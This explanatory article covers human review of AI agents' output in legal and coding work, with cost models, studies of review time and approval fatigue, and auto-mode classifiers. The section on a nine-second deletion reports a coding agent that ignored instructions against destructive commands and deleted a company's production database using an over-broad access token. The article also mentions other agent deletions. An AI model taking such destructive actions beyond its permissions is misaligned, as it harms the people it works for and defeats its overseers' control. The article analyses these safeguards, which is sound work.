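# Human review as a safeguard against AI agents' errors in legal, coding and other professional work

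## What human review of an agent's work is, and why products are built on it

Human-in-the-loop review means that an AI agent's work takes effect only after a person approves it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files or a command line. Many agents that companies now sell to lawyers, programmers and other professionals include this review. The agent prepares a draft, a memo or a code change, and someone with the relevant training approves, corrects or rejects it.

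An engineer can assign a long-standing bug to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary development environment, where it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests for up to 59 minutes a session. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that doesn't affect the main code until someone merges it. The agent can write to only one branch of the project and cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. An engineer reads the changed lines, then merges them, asks for corrections in a comment, or closes the request. If the project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says they must come from someone other than the engineer who assigned the task.

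The engineers in this case are doing deliverable review, in which a person checks the finished work, such as a brief or a code change, before anyone uses it. In action approval, by contrast, a person allows or refuses a single step, such as running a command, while the agent is still working. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses action approval in its Manual mode. In Anthropic's example, the agent stops before running a project's tests, shows the command "npm test", and asks whether to proceed. The user can agree once, agree to all such commands from then on, switch to a more automatic mode, or refuse.

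Action approval can stop harm the agent would do while working, such as deleting the wrong folder, and deliverable review can stop a bad result from reaching the people who would rely on it. A user can approve every command without reading the resulting code, and a reviewer can read every line of a pull request without knowing which commands the agent ran to produce it. GitHub sells products that use each kind of review. Its *Application card* for agents covers the cloud agent, which opens pull requests, and a command-line tool that asks permission before it modifies files or runs potentially dangerous commands.

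Some of these products have recently made human review optional. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic says this does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. For finished work, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the number a project requires. The setting is off by default.

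### The argument for putting a person at the end

The business case for human review fits into one inequality. Harrison Chase (2025), in *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, set out to explain why some agents succeed inside large companies and others fail. Chase named three factors: the value of the agent's work when it is right, the chance that it is right, and the cost when it is wrong. An agent is worth deploying when

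pV − (1 − p)L > C

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a good result, L the loss from a bad one, and C the cost of running the agent.

Some invented numbers show why the loss term matters so much. Suppose a good result is worth $1,000, a bad one costs $5,000, a run costs $20, and the agent succeeds four times in five. The expected gain is $800 and the expected loss $1,000, so the agent is not worth running even if it runs for free. Now cut the loss from a bad result to $500. The same agent, no more accurate than before, comes out $700 ahead before the $20 running cost. The success rate it needs in order to break even drops from about 84% to about 35%. (The reviewer's own time is missing from this sum, and it can be the largest item in it.)

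Chase has a commercial interest in the subject, because Chase runs LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, and the talk recommends two of its products. Chase credits many of the talk's ideas to a conversation with Assaf, the head of AI at the software company Monday.

Builders can work on each factor. To raise the value, Chase suggests choosing work that people already pay a lot for, such as the legal work that Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, helps with. Builders can also give agents larger tasks, such as a research report that takes a long time to produce, where older tools answered a question in five seconds. To raise the chance of success, Chase recommends taking some decisions away from the model. Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, an article based on an interview with Chase, defined an agent as any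 application that lets a language model control its flow. That control also makes agents unpredictable. Chase says a model told to do step B after step A might comply 90% of the time, while ordinary program code will keep the order every time.

Chase offers two ways to limit the harm an agent's failures can do. One is to make its actions reversible, so that people can easily undo their effects. Code is the standard example, because programmers keep a history of saved versions, called commits, and can return to an earlier one. Chase pointed to Replit, whose coding agent at the time saved a new commit whenever it changed a file. (It now saves checkpoints at milestones.) The other way is to have a human approve the agent's work. Chase's examples are the pull request and the "deep research" report. A deep research tool asks a few questions to pin down what the user wants, investigates, and returns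 a report. The user reads it and decides what to do with it, such as publishing it or emailing it to clients.

Approval of this kind, Chase said, "completely changes the cost calculations in people's minds". The words "in people's minds" matter because a good part of the talk is about how risky an agent seems to the people who must sign off on it. One LangChain customer showed a company review panel the record of its agent's steps, and the meeting ended early. But a panel can be just as reassured by a reviewer who misses most errors as by one who catches them. An error that passes review and reaches whoever uses the work does as much harm as it would have done without a reviewer. A good reviewer makes such errors less frequent, so in Chase's inequality the benefit of review belongs with the probabilities as much as with L.

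Reversal reduces the loss, but only for effects that someone can still change, and only once someone has noticed the mistake. The edited write-up of the talk notes that Chase's example shows that an earlier state of the code is recoverable, not that every outside effect is. Going back to last week's commit, for example, restores last week's code but does not recall 3,000 wrong invoices that this week's code sent out.

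In answer to an audience question, Chase said that putting a person at every step provides no value because each step is so small. Chase prefers a first-draft model, in which the agent does a great deal of work alone and a person comes in at a few key points. This is an argument for deliverable review over constant action approval, and most of the products below take that approach.

### Why law and software took it up early

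Chase's first factor explains part of it. Lawyers and programmers are expensive, so saving their hours saves money. Harvey's *How AI Agents are Changing the Way Lawyers do Legal Work* (2026) gives the example of a services agreement that used to take a first-year lawyer 40 hours to mark up. If an agent does the markup, the same lawyer might need only 5 hours to review it. This is a seller's illustration and isn't based on measurement. The article weakens it slightly by filling the remaining 35 hours with jobs such as catching a wrongly scoped plan and spotting a citation that does not quite support its claim, which are also review.

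Both professions also checked work routinely before they had agents. According to Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements*, most legal AI tools do work that junior attorneys and paralegals used to do: research, first drafts, due diligence and sorting through documents for a lawsuit. Senior lawyers always checked that work, and their professional rules require them to supervise it. Thomson Reuters reports that attorneys tend to think of the tools as junior colleagues who cannot yet work unsupervised. Review in software is less hierarchical, since engineers commonly review their peers' pull requests. A team that already reads every change before merging it can likewise review an agent's changes without a new procedure.

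The work also comes in pieces that one person can hand to another. In an Artificial Lawyer interview, *Harvey’s Gabe Pereyra on Legal Agents + World Models* (2026), Pereyra, a co-founder of Harvey, compares legal work to coding. An engineer downloads the code, changes it, and merges it with the changes colleagues have made in the meantime. A lawyer downloads a client's documents, does the research, writes a Word document, and has to reconcile it with everybody else's edits. Pereyra concedes that software has far better tools for this, because thousands of engineers may work on the same code at once, whereas lawyers mostly save a new version of a document.

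Mistakes in code are easier to reverse than mistakes in legal work. A team can usually back out a bad code change within minutes. A lawyer can correct a brief after filing it, but by then the judge and the other side have read it, and once both parties have signed a contract, it binds them. Other machines can also test code, which Pereyra (2026), in *Legal is Next*, counts among the reasons that agents changed engineering first. Chase made the same point about code and mathematics, and contrasted them with essays, for which it is unclear what being correct would mean. A legal argument is closer to an essay. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but deciding whether the case helps the client takes judgment. Law therefore depends more than software on human reviewers to catch mistakes.

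### What the products hand over, and to whom

Harvey's agents give the lawyer who set the task a marked-up contract with a list of issues, a memo, or an outline for questioning a witness, in the format a lawyer would expect from a colleague. Harvey writes that a lawyer must review all of this work before anyone relies on it or shares it, and that "Agents do not sign documents." It leaves it to each firm's policy to decide which work also needs a partner's signature. According to Harvey's current product page, *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment*, the user can let a task run from start to finish or approve the plan before the agent begins. The user also approves some actions while the agent is working. *Two Types of Legal Work. One Agentic Platform* (Ingraham, 2026) says that on long and complex matters, Harvey's agents log minor decisions for later inspection and pause to ask about anything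 that would materially change the direction of the work.

CoCounsel Legal, the rival product from Thomson Reuters, gained a tool in August 2026 that writes first-draft briefs for litigators. Thomson Reuters (2026) says lawyers stay in control of strategy, legal theory and final decisions. The same release includes a bulk review feature that asks up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents and puts the answers in a table. At both limits, the table would hold a million answers, which is more than any lawyer will check.

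Some coding products submit a finished pull request for review by the engineers the project's rules require, some ask the user to review individual commands, and some do both. Before GitHub's cloud agent completes a pull request, it also scans its code for security problems and has the company's AI reviewer check it. GitHub still tells customers to review and test the result. In its application card, it warns of overreliance, which it says happens mainly because mistakes in AI output can be hard to detect.

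That warning matters because human approval lowers the stakes of an agent's errors only as far as reviewers find those errors before they do harm. If the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewer finds, is 90%, one error in ten still gets through. If it is 20%, the firm pays for a reviewer but most of the errors still get through. The agents' makers expect reviewers to be the scarce resource. Pereyra writes that agents have made Harvey's engineers so productive that the bottlenecks are moving from writing code toward review, prioritization and coordination. Richard Tromans, who conducted the Artificial Lawyer interview, imagined a partner who receives 200 contracts in a day and will not review more than five of them. Whether an imperfect agent is worth using on expensive work therefore depends a good deal on how many of its errors the reviewer finds and how many hours the review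 takes.

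## Deciding whether review makes a task worth giving to an agent

Chase's inequality sets the value of an agent's good results against the loss from its bad ones, but it leaves the reviewer out. Including a reviewer means counting the errors that person finds, the cost of repairing them, and the cost of the review itself. The expected net value of giving a task to an agent becomes

(1 − q)V + qs(V − R) − q(1 − s)L − K − C

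Here q is the agent's error rate, the chance that its result contains an error serious enough to matter, and s is the reviewer's detection rate. With probability 1 − q the result is sound and the firm gets its full value, V. With probability qs the agent makes an error and the reviewer finds it, so the firm pays R to repair the error and still gets a sound result. With probability q(1 − s) the reviewer misses the error and the firm loses L. The firm pays K for the review and C for the agent's run whether or not there is an error.

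Suppose a firm uses an agent to mark up contracts. In this invented example, a good markup is worth $2,000, the agent makes a serious error in one contract out of ten, and each uncaught error costs $50,000. Running the agent costs $20 per contract, a review costs $400 and a repair costs $300. Without review, the firm loses an average of $3,220 per contract, because the expected loss of $5,000 from errors is much larger than the expected value of $1,800 from good markups. The firm gains an average of $1,033 per contract if a reviewer finds 90% of the errors, but loses $1,035 if the reviewer finds only half. It breaks even at a detection rate of about 70%.

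If someone could do the job without the agent, breaking even isn't enough to justify using it. Suppose a lawyer working without the agent would leave the firm $800 better off per contract. The reviewer then has to find more than about 85% of the agent's errors for the agent to be the better choice. The $800 should account for the cost of the lawyer's own mistakes and of any time spent checking the lawyer's work.

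A manager who asks only whether review helps could also mistake a poor review for a success. Any reviewer who finds more than about 8% of the errors is better than none. The reviewer who finds half of them leaves the firm $2,185 better off per contract than no review, even after the cost of the review. But the firm still loses money on the average contract and would do better to stop using the agent.

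The detection rate matters so much here because L is large. Each extra percentage point of detection is worth about $52 a contract, nearly all of it in avoided losses. A more accurate agent would also help. If the error rate fell to 5%, even the reviewer who finds half the errors would leave the firm about $270 ahead. Below an error rate of about 3.8%, the agent would be worth using without a reviewer. Below about 0.9%, even the reviewer who finds 90% of the errors would cost more than the errors they caught would have.

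The formula simplifies in ways that can make review look better than it is. It assumes that each result has at most one serious error, that repairs work, and that the reviewer never sends back work that was fine. L is also the average loss from errors that escape review, which may differ from the average loss from all errors. A reviewer who catches misspelled names but misses a liability cap with the wrong number of zeros could have a good detection rate and still let through the errors that account for most of the potential loss. A low average loss is also little reassurance for a firm that could not survive a single $5 million claim.

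### How long a reviewer should check

The formula treats K and s as fixed, but a reviewer can usually raise s by spending more time, which also raises K. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher who also works on an AI software product, models how much time is worth spending. The model measures everything in minutes, including the harm from an error the reviewer misses.

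A worker receives a draft that contains an error with probability q, and checks it for V minutes. (From here on, V stands for checking time and not for the value of the result.) If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from the mathematical theory of search, which researchers for the US Navy developed in the 1940s. It describes someone who looks steadily with no good idea of where the target is. The early minutes find the most. If κ is 5, then five minutes of checking finds 63% of the errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%.

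An error that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that the worker misses costs c minutes later on, often somebody else's minutes. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes, and the worker should go on checking for as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average. If the error rate is low enough, even the first minute fails that test. Checking does not pay at all when q is below

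κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A worker should check a model's drafts if it errs more often than that, and otherwise use them unchecked.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold. For the same example, the formulas give:

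| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the model's error rate from 30% to 3% saves the worker more than 11 minutes a draft, but just as many errors get through as before (last column). A better model reduces the errors that get through only once it is so good that the worker no longer checks at all. As the worker checks a draft, the chance that it still contains an unfound error falls. Once that chance reaches 0.85%, another minute of checking isn't worthwhile, whether the chance started at 30% or at 3%. The detection rate therefore falls as the model improves, so a low detection rate does not by itself prove that a reviewer is careless.

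Fewer errors will remain after review only if someone makes errors easier to find or treats escaped errors as more serious. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes would halve the share of drafts with an escaped error, to about 0.42%. Lijo therefore predicts that sources, tests and marked changes will improve quality more than a more accurate model will. Nobody has yet tested that prediction in the form Lijo gives it.

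The worker also has to know roughly how often the model errs, and underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. Suppose the model errs ten times as often as the worker believes, and its true error rate is above about 8.5%. In Lijo's example, the worker then appears to save about 12 minutes a draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Counting the time someone later spends dealing with those errors, the mistaken belief wastes 33.5 minutes a draft. A worker who thinks the model errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo advises anyone who can't estimate the rate accurately to guess too high.

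Several of these results depend on convenient assumptions. Like the dollar formula, the model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that repairs work. It also assumes the search formula above. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the share of escaped errors changed with the AI's error rate. The model also assumes that the worker reads the whole draft for the planned time. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, an error escapes in 0.60% of drafts when the AI errs 30% of the time and in 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better AI. The finding about over-trust holds for any detection curve. A worker who trusts the AI too much spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors.

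*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a similar rule for checking time, but its model also allows for errors that no amount of review will find, which limit the detection rate. If the firm's lawyers could find at most 60% of the errors in the contract example, however long they looked, they would never reach the 70% the firm needs to break even.

Lijo's model assumes that the reviewer cares about the ten hours as much as the person who will lose them. For an ordinary office, this is probably the model's most doubtful assumption. Suppose the reviewer cares only a tenth as much, as if the loss were 60 minutes. The threshold then rises from 0.85% to 10%, and the reviewer has no reason to check a model that errs on one draft in twelve. Reviewers who are judged on their speed but not on the errors they miss are in roughly this position.

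### Weighing minutes saved against errors let through

Measuring only time makes people who skip checking appear to use AI better than people who check. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks it reads well and passes it on after six minutes.

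Lijo proposes combining time and errors in a break-even defect cost, which is the average number of minutes saved per task divided by the number of extra errors let through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks has a break-even defect cost of 600 minutes, so it is worth using if an extra error takes less than ten hours to fix. Calculating this requires a blind audit of finished work done with and without the tool, but it doesn't require a theory of how people check work.

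Lijo calculates this number for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer using less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that. Current models may well do this task correctly, but the same calculation applies to any task that a current model does badly.

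These consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. Or they may have trusted it about the right amount but not cared very much, since nobody loses ten hours over a wrong answer in an experiment. Lijo points out that the published data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts of a brief with nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly reports. Some drafts contained a seeded error, a wrong figure that Lijo had put there on purpose. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. On those assumptions, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

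When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of these reviews it looked up either all nine figures in the brief or none. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above it checked everything. It would have done slightly better by making a few partial checks at the low rates, because a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

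Lijo then took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it was told the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none at the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused losses equivalent to 135 minutes. All of the harm came from checking less, because the reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error.

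In another version, Lijo told the reviewing model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not help much. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used one model, which did arithmetic with prices that Lijo had written into its instructions, and human reviewers rarely get such prices. It also left the most surprising prediction untested. Nine lookups covered the whole brief and caught every seeded error, so no errors could remain once the reviewer decided to check everything. A lawyer can't check a long contract that completely.

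In one part of the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote 20 briefs without an error. Sonnet, which had no information about Haiku's record, checked every line and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Sonnet could have skipped the review at those stakes, but nobody could have known that without first auditing dozens of drafts.

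### How review time caps the gain

If a person reviews everything the agent produces, the job takes at least as long as the review. Claims about the speed of AI often leave out this time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers. OpenAI said that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, but that these figures covered only the models' running time and fees, and left out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of putting the results to use.

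The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), did count review time. On the 220 tasks analyzed, an expert took 404 minutes on average and OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5, which makes the model 90 times as fast. But an expert also needed 109 minutes to assess the model's work. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, and the calculation assumes that the expert does the whole job by hand in the other 61% of cases. The total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, and reviews each of them, the expert is 1.39 times as fast.

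GPT-4o, the weakest of the four OpenAI models in this calculation, made the expert slower. It won 12.5% of its comparisons, and the expert worked at 0.87 times the unaided speed when the model got one attempt and 0.46 times when it got repeated attempts. The expert spent almost two hours reading each rejected draft and still had the work to do.

It is harsh to assume that the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, since many of them probably needed only a few corrections. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. Lijo recalculated the one-attempt figure as if repairs took no time. The expert would then spend only 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 minutes reviewing, and would be 3.56 times as fast. The true figure for this way of working lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the expert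 only about 3.7 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job can't make the whole job faster than the remaining parts allow. A better model than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, should move the result toward the top of the range, but can't move it any higher unless reviewers work faster or review only some of the work.

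The 109 minutes in GDPval is the time graders took to judge submissions for the study, which may differ from the time an ordinary review takes at work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the time that colleagues and supervisors spend checking human work, which makes the agent look worse by comparison. They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions as catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error.

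Few more recent measurements include checking, and the closest found a modest gain. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested an AI design tool sold by their employer, Figma, in a randomized trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the finished design matched a reference picture, so the times include corrections. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of the gain went to the product managers. The designers' time savings were not statistically significant overall, but they were on the most complex task. Comparing a design with a picture is also much easier than deciding whether a contract protects a client.

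Some comparisons still show large time savings without counting review. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of agents on auditors' working papers, the typical agent run took 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors would need an estimated 2 to 12 hours. According to the paper, the auditors' estimates exclude senior review and corrective rework, so the gap does not show that agents would save that much time in practice.

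The most useful number for choosing tasks may be the time it takes to check the work as a share of the time it takes to do it. In GDPval that share was 27%. In Harvey's illustration of a 40-hour markup that takes 5 hours to review, it is 12.5%, which would allow a speedup of up to eight times. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, uses the same ratio to separate two kinds of work. Pulling names and dates out of documents can be worth giving to an agent even if a person reviews every result, because confirming a date is much quicker than finding it. Work that consists mostly of judgment is not worth handing over under full review, because checking a decision takes nearly as long as making it.

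Following Chase's advice to give agents larger tasks raises the value of each result but does not necessarily improve this ratio. In the framework of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a person's effort on standard reports grows in proportion to their length, because no program can check them and someone has to read them. For routine bug fixes, human effort stays about the same as the task gets bigger, because tests can check the fixes automatically.

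### When reviewers run out of time

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer has time for every draft. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs times the time needed to review each one cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. If the partner who receives 200 contracts in a day gave each the 12 minutes recommended in Lijo's example for a 10% error rate, the review would take 40 hours. The paper cites evidence that when promotions cut the time patent examiners were allotted for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

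This can be a sensible response to a heavy workload rather than laziness. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one draft delays every other task in the queue, so each minute delays more work when the reviewer is busy. The best response is to let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the rest. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer as a result. The reviewer, who at first examined any draft with at least an 11% chance of containing an error, then examines only those with at least a 33% chance.

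Errors that reviewers miss also come back to the same people as repair work. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore require that review time plus expected repair time be less than the time the job takes by hand. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, and 15% of the results later need repairs that average about 2 hours 20 minutes. The average with AI is 51 minutes, so the task passes the test. Even so, tasks wait longer in the queue than they would without AI, because a few long repairs delay everything behind them. The exception is when the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand.

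He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Ten months later, the average developer was opening about twice as many pull requests, and the average reviewer was handling about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so the reduction in human review caused no obvious harm, although He and colleagues treat reversals as only a coarse sign of quality.

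AI reviewers may not ease the load on human reviewers either. In a survey at a large multinational company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review did not have an easier time keeping up with the volume.

A firm that measures its reviewers during a small trial, when they have plenty of time, may therefore use too high a detection rate in the formula. In the contract example, if the rate fell from 90% to 70% as the volume grew, that would eliminate the gain.

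## Choosing which steps and results are held for approval

Reviewers do not have time to approve everything an agent does, so whoever sets up the review has to decide when the agent must stop and ask. It can ask for approval of its plan before it starts, for permission before a particular action, for help when it is unsure how to continue, or for approval of the finished work.

### When an agent can stop and ask

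Approving a plan usually takes one interruption per task, before the agent has acted on the plan. Misunderstood requests and poor choices of approach are easiest to correct then, because there is no work to throw away. Plan approval also fits how people already share decisions with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. However, approving a plan doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes in carrying it out, or from taking actions it thinks of later when it runs into an unforeseen problem.

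Action approval can stop both, because the agent asks just before each step. It also interrupts people far more. In the same sessions, each user message set off about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four exchanges, so an agent that asked before every action would interrupt its user roughly 40 times a session. Claude Code does not ask before reading files, so the real number is lower. The user also sees only one command at a time, and can approve a series of reasonable commands that together produce the wrong result.

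An agent that asks only when it is unsure interrupts less, and mostly on hard tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it. Of all the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get confirmation before acting. These questions can prevent errors that come from missing information, but not errors the agent makes confidently. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

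Reviewing the finished work interrupts the reviewer only once, but for a long time, such as the 109 minutes experts needed in GDPval. The reviewer can catch a mistake from any earlier stage if it shows in the result. But a wrong plan wastes the whole run, and the review comes too late to stop the agent from deleting, sending or publishing something along the way.

### A deletion in nine seconds

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system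 used for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the backups stored with it were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the account, far more access than the job needed. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead sent its request directly to Railway's servers, which carried it out immediately.

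Reviewing the deliverable could not have prevented the deletion, because there was no deliverable yet. Approving a plan probably would not have helped either, since the agent turned to deletion only after it got stuck. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was also under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. An approval point stops the action until a person answers, even if the agent ignores its instructions. The agent did not ask for help. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, although an agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

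Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. That might have worked, but only if the person confirming knew what was on the volume. The agent's request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not mention production.

Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. It also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests from programs. A customer who notices a wrong deletion within that time can therefore cancel it, whether or not anyone approved it.

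In two other cases, the damage depended just as much on backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The file-storage service Dropbox still had copies. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a newspaper report that an AI agent had deleted a Swedish production company's finished edit of a reality series weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster denies that an agent acted independently and blames human error and a backup that did not work. The raw footage survives, but the company has to edit the season again.

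### What happens when people approve every action

A company worried about cases like PocketOS might make a person approve everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well that works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

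Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. That leaves 110 commands that neither stopped. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. The drop in testers' refusals fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones. But Anthropic does not say that it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so part of the drop may have another cause. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker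 and less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five testers in six approved the command even early on.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be right, but rejection rates don't measure how many errors people catch. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. People may also reject a plan because they have thought of one they prefer, without having found an error.

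Users' settings provide better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its staff to approve an agent's actions may therefore find that they have quietly stopped reviewing them.

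Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer about to delete their employer's customer records would. Anthropic reported the classifier's detection rate but not how many harmless commands it blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, developers working on their own projects would miss most dangerous commands even if they caught three times as many as the testers did.

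### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Asking less often might help people take each question more seriously, and it makes reading each question a better use of their time. Suppose a user needs ten seconds on average to spot a harmful command, and a harmful command loses them eight hours of work if it runs. By Lijo's formula, reading commands saves time only if more than about one in 2,900 is harmful. If an agent asks about every test run and text search, the share of harmful commands may fall below that rate. If it asks only about actions that could do real damage, a much larger share of its requests will deserve a refusal.

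A workable rule for when an agent needs approval can rest on three properties of an action: whether someone can easily undo it, how much harm it could do, and who would suffer the harm. An agent can take a reversible action without approval if the effects stay within its user's own work. It should ask before taking an action that is hard to undo if the harm could be serious or could fall on other people. It should also ask before taking a reversible action if others could suffer serious harm before anyone reversed it, as they might when a faulty payment system goes live. It doesn't need approval for an irreversible but trivial action, such as deleting a temporary file it created.

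Anthropic rates the size of the harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

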